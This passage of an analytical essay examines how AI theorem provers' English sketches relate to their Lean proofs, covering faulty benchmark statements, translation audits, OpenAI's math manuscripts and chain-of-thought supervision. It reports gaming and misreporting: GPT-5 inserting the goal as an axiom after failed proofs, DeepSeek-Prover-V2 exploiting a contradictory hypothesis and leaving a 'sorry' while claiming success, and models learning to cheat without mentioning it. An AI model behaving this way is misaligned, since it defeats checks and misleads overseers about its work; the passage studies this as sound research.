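A later audit, *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026), seems to contradict this finding. It checked 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover, and found no `sorry` in any of them. All 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs also passed its strictest standard, which doesn't allow a proof to rely on Lean's compiler. The other 11 Kimina proofs used `native_decide`.

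The number 438 probably resolves the conflict. The original release contained 439 proofs, 217 for the test problems and 222 for the validation problems. DeepSeek later removed the incomplete one, leaving 438, so Yang and colleagues almost certainly audited the corrected release.

(The revised paper says that the large model didn't use the trick, but one forum user suspected that it had written the removed proof. There is another possible source. The paper says that the validation proofs came partly from the training pipeline, in which a small prover filled in the details. That pipeline solved 90.2% of the validation problems, or 220 of 244, and the original table seems to count the removed proof among those 220.)

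The audit is good evidence that the current files are sound. It can't show how many bad proofs earned a reward during training, because nobody has published those proofs. Yang and colleagues also tried to audit Goedel-Prover-V2, but its "released proofs" for miniF2F were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

They also looked for mismatches between the English problems and the formal statements, using a language model that measures how similar two texts are. It marked 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test items as misaligned, close to the rate experts had found in an earlier study, though it may not have flagged the same problems. A score based on similar wording could easily miss `1 / m`, which looks right but has the wrong meaning. The figure is a reason to doubt premise 2 in general, but it is weak evidence about any particular theorem.

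### A theorem with an impossible assumption

The same kind of division spoiled a miniF2F test problem called `mathd_algebra_275`. In English, the problem says that (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5 and asks for the value of (⁴√11)^(6x+2). To solve it, square the given equation, which gives (⁴√11)^(6x−6) = 1/25, and multiply by (⁴√11)⁸ = 121. The answer is 121/25. This was the formal statement:

```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
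    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by sorry
```

Lean treats the 1/4 in the exponent as a division of natural numbers, so it equals 0. Then 11⁰ is 1, every power of 1 is 1, and the assumption `h` becomes 1 = 1/5. No number x satisfies `h`, so any conclusion follows from it.

In *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), a forum thread about errors in DeepSeek's own benchmark, Zhu pointed out that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved this problem by using the fault. Its proof begins with `exfalso`, which changes the goal to `False`, and then derives the contradiction from `h`. The single command `norm_num at h`, which simplifies the arithmetic in `h`, is enough for this. Kimina-Prover had not solved the same faulty problem. Zhu then submitted a correction to the miniF2F version that both teams used, and its maintainers accepted it the same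 day.

The kernel checked the proof correctly. The theorem as stated is true, but it isn't the one in the English problem, so premise 2 fails and the proof establishes nothing about ⁴√11. In the revised paper, Ren and colleagues describe a similar case in which their model used inconsistent assumptions to prove a problem from a combinatorics benchmark.

The thread on ProverBench includes another way to make the same mistake. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The formal version states these two facts as axioms, but in a way that makes them apply to *every* such function T. The function that is always 0 is one of them, so the first axiom implies that 0 = 3. About a third of the benchmark's problems contained axioms. (Here `#print axioms` would at least have listed them.)

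Many other formal statements have similar faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports an audit of about 10,000 problems in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Automatic tools flagged 4,833 possible faults and certified 398 of them, including statements with counterexamples and statements that hold only because their assumptions are impossible. Correcting the faults raised some provers' scores and lowered others', because a fault can make a problem either impossible or trivial to prove.

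A prover can find some of these faults without any English. It can test for impossible assumptions by trying to derive `False` from them, which would have exposed `mathd_algebra_275`. It can also try to prove the negation of the theorem. Neither test can find a statement that is true and consistent but too easy, like the two that Tsoukalas corrected in PutnamBench.

### When the model writes the theorem as well

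A model that translates the problem itself, instead of getting the formal statement from a benchmark, can cheat more directly by choosing a theorem it can prove.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models do this. They gave 303 logic problems, each with English premises and a conclusion, to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The model had to state the premises as Lean axioms and then prove the conclusion, disprove it, or report that it could do neither. Nothing in Lean's library constrains such a translation, so a model could get an easy proof by adding the conclusion as an axiom.

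In the first set of tests, the model wrote the translation and the proof together. In one version, it could choose its own answer. In another, it had to prove an assigned answer, and each problem ran twice, once in each direction, so a faithful translation should have allowed a proof at most once. A third version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, to encourage the model to distort the premises.

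Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating. When the models were free to choose, they gave a definite answer in 57% to 73% of cases, and 94% to 98% of those answers were right. When told to prove a particular answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. A language model classified 124 of their wrong answers and attributed 95 to faithful translations. The hint may have had some effect, since about a third of the wrong answers with the hint (17 cases) involved an unfaithful translation, compared with 16% without it (12 cases), but these counts are small.

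Dividing the work into two stages made the problem worse. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and then had to supply a proof without changing them. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added axioms at the second stage, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. It tended to do this after a proof had failed. Comparing the two versions of the code reveals the added axioms. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the first, and comparing the versions can't detect that.

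This is mildly reassuring for premise 2, but the study covers only two models from 2025 and short logic problems, and correct answers could still have rested on wrong translations that nobody flagged. A translation can also be wrong without cheating, which is probably why MAGENTA verified five wrong answers.

### Whether reading the sketch helps

In two of the cases Kim and colleagues describe, the problem was visible in DeepSeek-R1's English. In one, the conclusion was about "a design by Max", which the model translated as a design that Max *adores*. This change is explicit in the chain of thought, but the language model that judged the translations missed the error.

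In the other case, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Connecting the two requires the fact that those games took place in Tokyo. R1 translated both sentences as the same statement, which made the proof trivial, as it had noted in its chain of thought. The final answer was correct and the proof checked, so without the chain of thought, a reader would have had to compare the premise with the axiom to find the fault.

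Researchers picked out these two examples, so we can't infer from them how often reading helps. But they show that the text can contain a warning that is absent from a successful check.

A mismatch between an informal argument and the formal proof can also point to an error in the formal statement. Tsoukalas found the two faulty PutnamBench statements while reading the formal proofs alongside informal ones. If a problem normally takes a page of work and the Lean proof takes a few lines, the model may have found a shortcut, or the statement may be missing a condition. With `mathd_algebra_275`, a sketch of the English problem would square the given equation, while the Lean proof refutes it. A reader who compared the two would have good reason to recheck `h`.

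A sketch is less helpful if it is also about the faulty statement. If someone misstates the squares theorem as a claim about *some* square, the sketch can be "take n = 0", and the Lean proof will do the same. The two match, and the only clue to the error is that both are too short for the original problem.

Sometimes there is no sketch to read. The small DeepSeek model produced its surprising results in the mode that writes only Lean, and people caught the gap by reading the code. They noticed that the code hardly proved anything and ignored most of the assumptions, which a reader can see without knowing about the bug.

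Most mismatches probably have harmless causes. For example, `linarith` replaces several lines of algebra, or a prover checks 91 cases instead of using a factorisation. Treating every mismatch as a sign of a faulty theorem would waste a lot of time, so it makes sense to run the automatic tests first.

### How much of the argument survives

If comparator has accepted a proof and `#print axioms` lists only the standard axioms, Premise 1 holds about as well as it can. According to The Lean Language Reference, we must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator itself, the sandbox and the statement in the trusted file. The sketch isn't on that list. The kernel would have accepted the same proof whatever sketch came before it, so a mismatch between sketch and proof is no evidence against the theorem as stated.

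Premise 2 has to be checked separately for each theorem, and no version of Lean can complete that check, because Lean has no access to what people meant. The premise usually holds on a well-maintained benchmark, but two errors among the 49 PutnamBench problems that DeepSeek solved is a rate of 4%, and those problems had already been public for some time. Readers should expect to do more of this checking themselves when a model has only just formalised the theorem itself.

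A mismatch between the sketch and the Lean proof can help a reader decide what to reread first. Since the mismatch casts no doubt on the checked theorem, the reader can start with the theorem's statement, and in particular with any assumption that the sketch relies on and the Lean proof ignores or contradicts.

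## What a mismatch costs when people rely on the sketch

Contrary to premise 3 of the argument, people want more from a prover than to know that the theorem is true. Mathematicians read proofs to borrow lemmas and learn methods, supervisors may read a prover's reasoning to find out what it was doing, and developers train models on the text.

### A published paper with a Lean proof beside it

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model, and announced them in a post called "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

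Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results have a Lean proof, a figure from OpenAI's repository. That would be about 156 results if each family has one main result. For the others, the English text is the only proof readers have. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) cites a separate document on the scope of the formalization for at least one result.

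The worst known errors were in manuscripts without Lean proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. All three came from the group without Lean proofs, as thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, points out. (OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.)

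OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer hypotheses, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It isn't clear whether any of these manuscripts already had a Lean proof. If any did, a faulty English proof may have accompanied a valid formal one. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of text and code across the 722.

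In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean proof with the proof in the paper and found that they do not correspond.

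One of their examples is a lemma about periodic functions F of two variables that average to zero. The operator N differentiates a function in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes this. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The paper and the closest Lean theorem then bound N⁻¹F as follows, where C and K don't depend on F:

| Version | Bound |
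|---|---|
| English paper | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

The paper's argument is short enough to check by hand. It splits F into waves with different frequencies k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives by a further |k|^m, so the resulting waves shrink like 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite if the exponent is above 2, so an exponent of 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and ends with an exponent of 4, which is more than necessary.

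The published estimate therefore looks correct, but the Lean theorem doesn't establish it. For a wave that repeats 100 times across the unit square, each extra derivative multiplies the size by 2π · 100, or about 628. Constants aside, the Lean bound is weaker by that factor. Someone who cited the published lemma because "the paper is verified in Lean" would be relying on a claim Lean hasn't checked.

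Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in an estimate involving the pressure. The paper's bound depends on one quantity, B, while the Lean bound also depends on another, A, and has a different proof. The paper shows that A limits how large B can be, but deriving the paper's bound from the Lean one would require B to limit how large A can be. Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the paper's proof is correct.

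A Lean proof can also fail to support a paper's claims about its *method*. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that tr(A²), the sum of the diagonal entries of A², is at least 0 for any real symmetric matrix A. The written proof changes coordinates so that A is diagonal, which shows that tr(A²) is the sum of the squares of A's eigenvalues. The model's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and shows that tr(A²) is the sum of the squares of A's entries.

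Both arguments are correct, but the written proof also shows that no eigenvalue of A is larger in absolute value than √tr(A²), while the Lean proof shows this for the entries of A. If a paper presented the diagonalisation as its main contribution, the Lean proof would confirm the theorem without checking the diagonalisation.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem, because mathematical English can be ambiguous. This worst-case result rules out a program that always translates correctly, but people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

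### Taking the theorem from Lean

The best argument that a mismatch does little harm is that readers can take the theorem from Lean and treat the English as commentary. In an earlier release, in August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document, with a formal proof of each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who relied on Lean would have to check the formal statements and the definitions they use, instead of every step in the 249 pages.

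The reply also works for the main Navier–Stokes result. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI has responded to the comparison by saying that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the disagreement between the two texts is no reason to doubt the theorem.

If the written proof doesn't match the Lean proof, mathematicians have a verified proof that the paper doesn't explain and a written proof that Lean hasn't verified. They would have to read the Lean code to learn how the verified proof works, and referee the written proof in the usual way before relying on it, so the Lean proof saves them less work than it first appears to.

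Commentary also has to be readable. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the 722 manuscripts AI garbage. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. When neither the English nor the Lean is readable, experts learn little beyond the fact that the theorem is true.

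Many of the manuscripts have no Lean proof, so readers can't rely on Lean for the theorem. By the repository's own figure, fewer than half of the main results have one. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but he worries about the ones without formal proofs.

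A mismatch is most likely to cause trouble in the lemmas, because other people may build on them without needing the main theorem. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) shows that a paper's smaller results deserve separate checking. Its developers ran their system on three of their own papers. In one, it proved all twelve results as printed. In another, it proved 20 of 29 and refuted two that could not be repaired. Neither was a main result, so a Lean file for the main results alone could have missed both.

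A publisher could therefore provide a list that links each definition, lemma and theorem in the paper to its Lean version and marks those that have none. PaperFormalizer also links each Lean hypothesis to the assumption in the paper that it formalizes, so an author can confirm the match without reading the proofs. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that helps build such a list. A language model judges which items match, and ordinary software checks whether the Lean proofs are complete. LeanTrail agreed with human annotators about 92% of the time on 98 items from three projects.

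With about eight wrong entries in a hundred, someone still has to check the list, but correcting it is much easier than searching a large Lean project for each lemma. With the list, a reader who compared the two bounds carefully would have seen the missing derivative in OpenAI's lemma. The list wouldn't show whether Lean proves a matching lemma by the published method, so authors who want credit for a method still need a reader to follow the argument.

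### Reading the reasoning to see what a prover did

A supervisor may want to know whether a prover solved the problem as intended, exploited a fault in the statement, or tried to get an incomplete proof past the checker. The chain of thought sometimes seems to show which it did. In an appendix to FATE, Jiang and colleagues describe two behaviors that they observed in DeepSeek-Prover-V2 but not in DeepSeek-V3 or R1. When its attempts failed, the model sometimes questioned whether the problem was correct. It also sometimes took a shortcut that its own text described as cheating.

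Jiang and colleagues give one example of each but no rates, so these remarks could be common or very rare. The examples show two ways such remarks can be wrong.

The problem that the model questioned, about prime ideals in a ring, was sound. The model had misread Lean's definition of an ideal's height, then reached a contradiction and attributed it to the problem. A supervisor who took the remark seriously would have looked for the error in the theorem instead of in the model's reading of Lean.

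In the other example, the model left the proof as a `sorry` and correctly called this cheating. But it also wrote that the proof met the requirements of the Lean problem, which was false because FATE's checks reject any proof that contains `sorry`. Jiang and colleagues call the cheating "conscious". The remark shows that the model could describe the shortcut correctly, but we can't tell from the text whether that description influenced the choice to take the shortcut.

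Even a fairly good warning sign can produce mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 formal statements are faulty, and the model flags half of the faulty statements and a tenth of the sound ones as doubtful. That gives 20 correct flags and 96 false alarms, so only about 17% of the flags point to a real fault. The model also misses the other 20 faulty statements.

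Researchers could measure the real figures by mixing known faulty statements, such as those found by benchmark audits, with corrected versions of the same problems. They would count how often the model flags each kind as faulty, and how often it proves a faulty theorem by exploiting the fault without mentioning it. The last number matters most to a supervisor, because most of the time the model would flag nothing.

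When a model's text mentions no problem, that is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The small DeepSeek model exploited the `apply?` bug in a mode where it writes no reasoning before the code. But R1's reasoning did reveal two of the bad translations that Kim and colleagues describe. A supervisor should therefore read the text for signs of problems, but shouldn't accept a proof because the text shows none.

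The supervisor often can't see the full text of a model's reasoning. OpenAI released abridged summaries of its model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. A summary could easily leave out a brief remark about a shortcut, even if nobody meant to hide it, because the remark isn't part of the mathematics. In FATE's evaluation, the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 was hidden, but their visible output included an English solution. That solution is useful to a reader, but it may omit things a supervisor would have noticed in the hidden text.

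OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports. Sutherland thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. A Lean proof can't verify OpenAI's claim, because one agent, a thousand agents, or a person could have produced the same file.

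### Letting the checker do the supervising

The strongest reply is that the checker catches an invalid proof regardless of the sketch. If the model leaves a `sorry`, Lean's tools find it, and if it writes a misleading sketch before a valid proof, the theorem is still true. This makes a prover much easier to supervise than a model that gives medical advice, which no program can check. Anyone who only needs correct theorems would do better to spend money on a stricter checker than on people to read the reasoning.

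Much of what a supervisor wants to know is also in the checker's records. A developer can count how often a prover submits a file with a `sorry`, changes the theorem, or redefines the notation, without relying on the model's description of its own behavior. In FATE's example, the leftover `sorry` is better evidence of the shortcut than the remark about cheating.

The reply holds only if the checker is sound and the theorem is the right one, and the `apply?` bug and the faulty benchmark statements show that neither is guaranteed. A remark in the text such as "the hypotheses seem contradictory" gives people something specific to check.

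The reply also doesn't apply to the manuscripts that have no Lean version, because the checker has no formal proof to check. According to thezvi, OpenAI prompted the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. That could encourage it to write a paper that looks finished but has a gap in its argument. The full reasoning might show where the model had doubts, but for most families OpenAI hasn't published even a summary of it.

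### Training on text that nobody grades

Rewarding a model for proofs that pass a formal check does not directly train it to write accurate English sketches. Most models that translate proofs into Lean learn from whether Lean accepts or rejects the result (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, *AIPROVER*, 2026), so training can reward even a proof of the wrong theorem.

Their own system has a more detailed reward. A complete proof gets 0.30 if its theorem doesn't match the English one, 0.60 if it partly matches, and between 0.90 and 1 if it fully matches. The reward doesn't measure whether the proof follows the written argument. They say no reliable check for this exists, because the available methods use language models as judges, which are inconsistent and too slow to grade large numbers of attempts.

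Training indirectly favors correct sketches to some extent. When an attempt earns a reward, training makes the whole output more likely, including the English. If correct sketches lead to valid proofs more often than wrong ones, as in the earlier invented example, they will also earn more rewards, even though nobody has graded the English. This effect disappears if the prover succeeds equally often after a correct or a wrong sketch.

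FATE provides rare evidence of how different kinds of training may affect a model's English reasoning. Jiang and colleagues compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-R1, which all come from the same base model. They looked for *effective reflection*, the ability to find a flaw in an argument, work out what is wrong and repair it.

DeepSeek-V3 tended to skip the hard part of a proof. When asked to prove that a certain ideal is prime, it reduced the problem to showing that a polynomial can't be factored. This was the main difficulty, but DeepSeek-V3 cited it as a known result instead of proving it.

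DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote more detailed arguments but often changed approach without fixing anything. One problem was to show that a group with 56 elements is not *simple*, meaning that it has a normal subgroup other than itself and the trivial one. Such a group has either one or eight subgroups with seven elements. If there is only one, it is normal. If there are eight, they contain 8 · 6 = 48 elements of order 7, which leaves eight elements. Those eight must form the only subgroup with eight elements, so that subgroup is normal.

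The model had already reached the step about the last eight elements, which finishes the proof. It then introduced what it called a more straightforward way, dropped it, switched to a different method with an uncorrected counting error, and returned to counting elements. Phrases such as "this is still not correct" sound like self-correction, but the changes didn't improve the argument.

R1 sometimes corrected its own mistakes. In a problem about a group with 1,785 elements, its first count left out the elements whose order is not prime. While translating the count into Lean, R1 went back and corrected the English. But its proof still failed, because the general argument used a number that was valid in only one of eight cases.

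The prover's English proofs on FATE-H were much less accurate than R1's, but at 39% they were about as accurate as V3's, at 40%. V3's chains of thought were part of the prover's training data, so the gap with R1 doesn't support the conclusion that rewarding checked proofs made the prover worse at reasoning in English. The prover may never have had R1's ability to reflect, in which case its training failed to add that ability rather than removing it.

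The reward is an even less convincing explanation because DeepSeek trained R1 largely by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't directly grade the reasoning either. The models also differed in their training problems, their starting examples and the kind of answer they learned to produce, and any of these could explain the gap.

The evidence about reflection is a set of selected examples rather than a count of successful and unsuccessful corrections. Some of the comparison is also uneven, because V3 wrote so little English on one problem that Jiang and colleagues had to illustrate its idea from the Lean code. They leave open whether the prover's weak reflection is a side effect of its training. A developer could test this by training copies of one model on the same problems and starting examples, with a different reward for each copy, and having experts grade the English.

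### Leaving the prover free to write badly

Developers have a good reason not to grade the sketch. It may be most useful as scratch work, where the model can try a doubtful idea, make a rough estimate or leave an argument unfinished. If every sentence had to be true, the model might avoid the risky attempts that lead to a proof.

FATE contains a hint that extra demands can make the reasoning worse. As mentioned earlier, R1's English proofs were better when the prompt didn't ask for Lean. These are the results on the 100 FATE-X problems:

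| What the prompt asked for | Correct in English |
|---|---|
| A proof in English, without showing the formal statement | 43% |
| A proof in English, with the formal statement shown | 39% |
| A Lean proof | 33% |
| A Lean proof, with the mathematics written out first | 32% |

Requiring the English to match the Lean line by line might reduce accuracy further. But Jiang and colleagues didn't test this, and with one attempt per problem, a difference of ten points could partly be chance.

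Constraining a prover's text doesn't always reduce the number of proofs it finds. DeepSeek's consistency reward, which favoured proofs that kept the planned lemmas, reportedly improved accuracy. The reward constrained the plan at a few important points and left the rest of the text free. Whether a constraint helps probably depends on what it controls, so a rule against constraining the text at all would be too broad.

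A badly chosen constraint could also make the text less useful to supervisors. If a developer penalised every chain of thought that mentioned cheating, the model could avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. If the second was easier to learn, the model would continue to cheat and the developer would no longer be warned. Penalising the cheating itself would be safer, and Lean's tools can detect it when it involves a `sorry`.

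A better way to get readable explanations is to have the prover write a separate one after Lean accepts the proof. Researchers could grade how well that explanation matches the finished code without penalising earlier false starts. The explanation would help mathematicians understand the Lean proof, and it could serve as the paper that accompanies the code.

A supervisor would still need the scratch work, because the later explanation could describe the final proof perfectly and omit every failed attempt and shortcut. Developers would therefore need to keep both texts, even if the scratch work is too messy to publish. Keeping both takes few resources compared with finding the proof, but people would still need to grade the explanation for the grades to be reliable, until the automatic judges improve.
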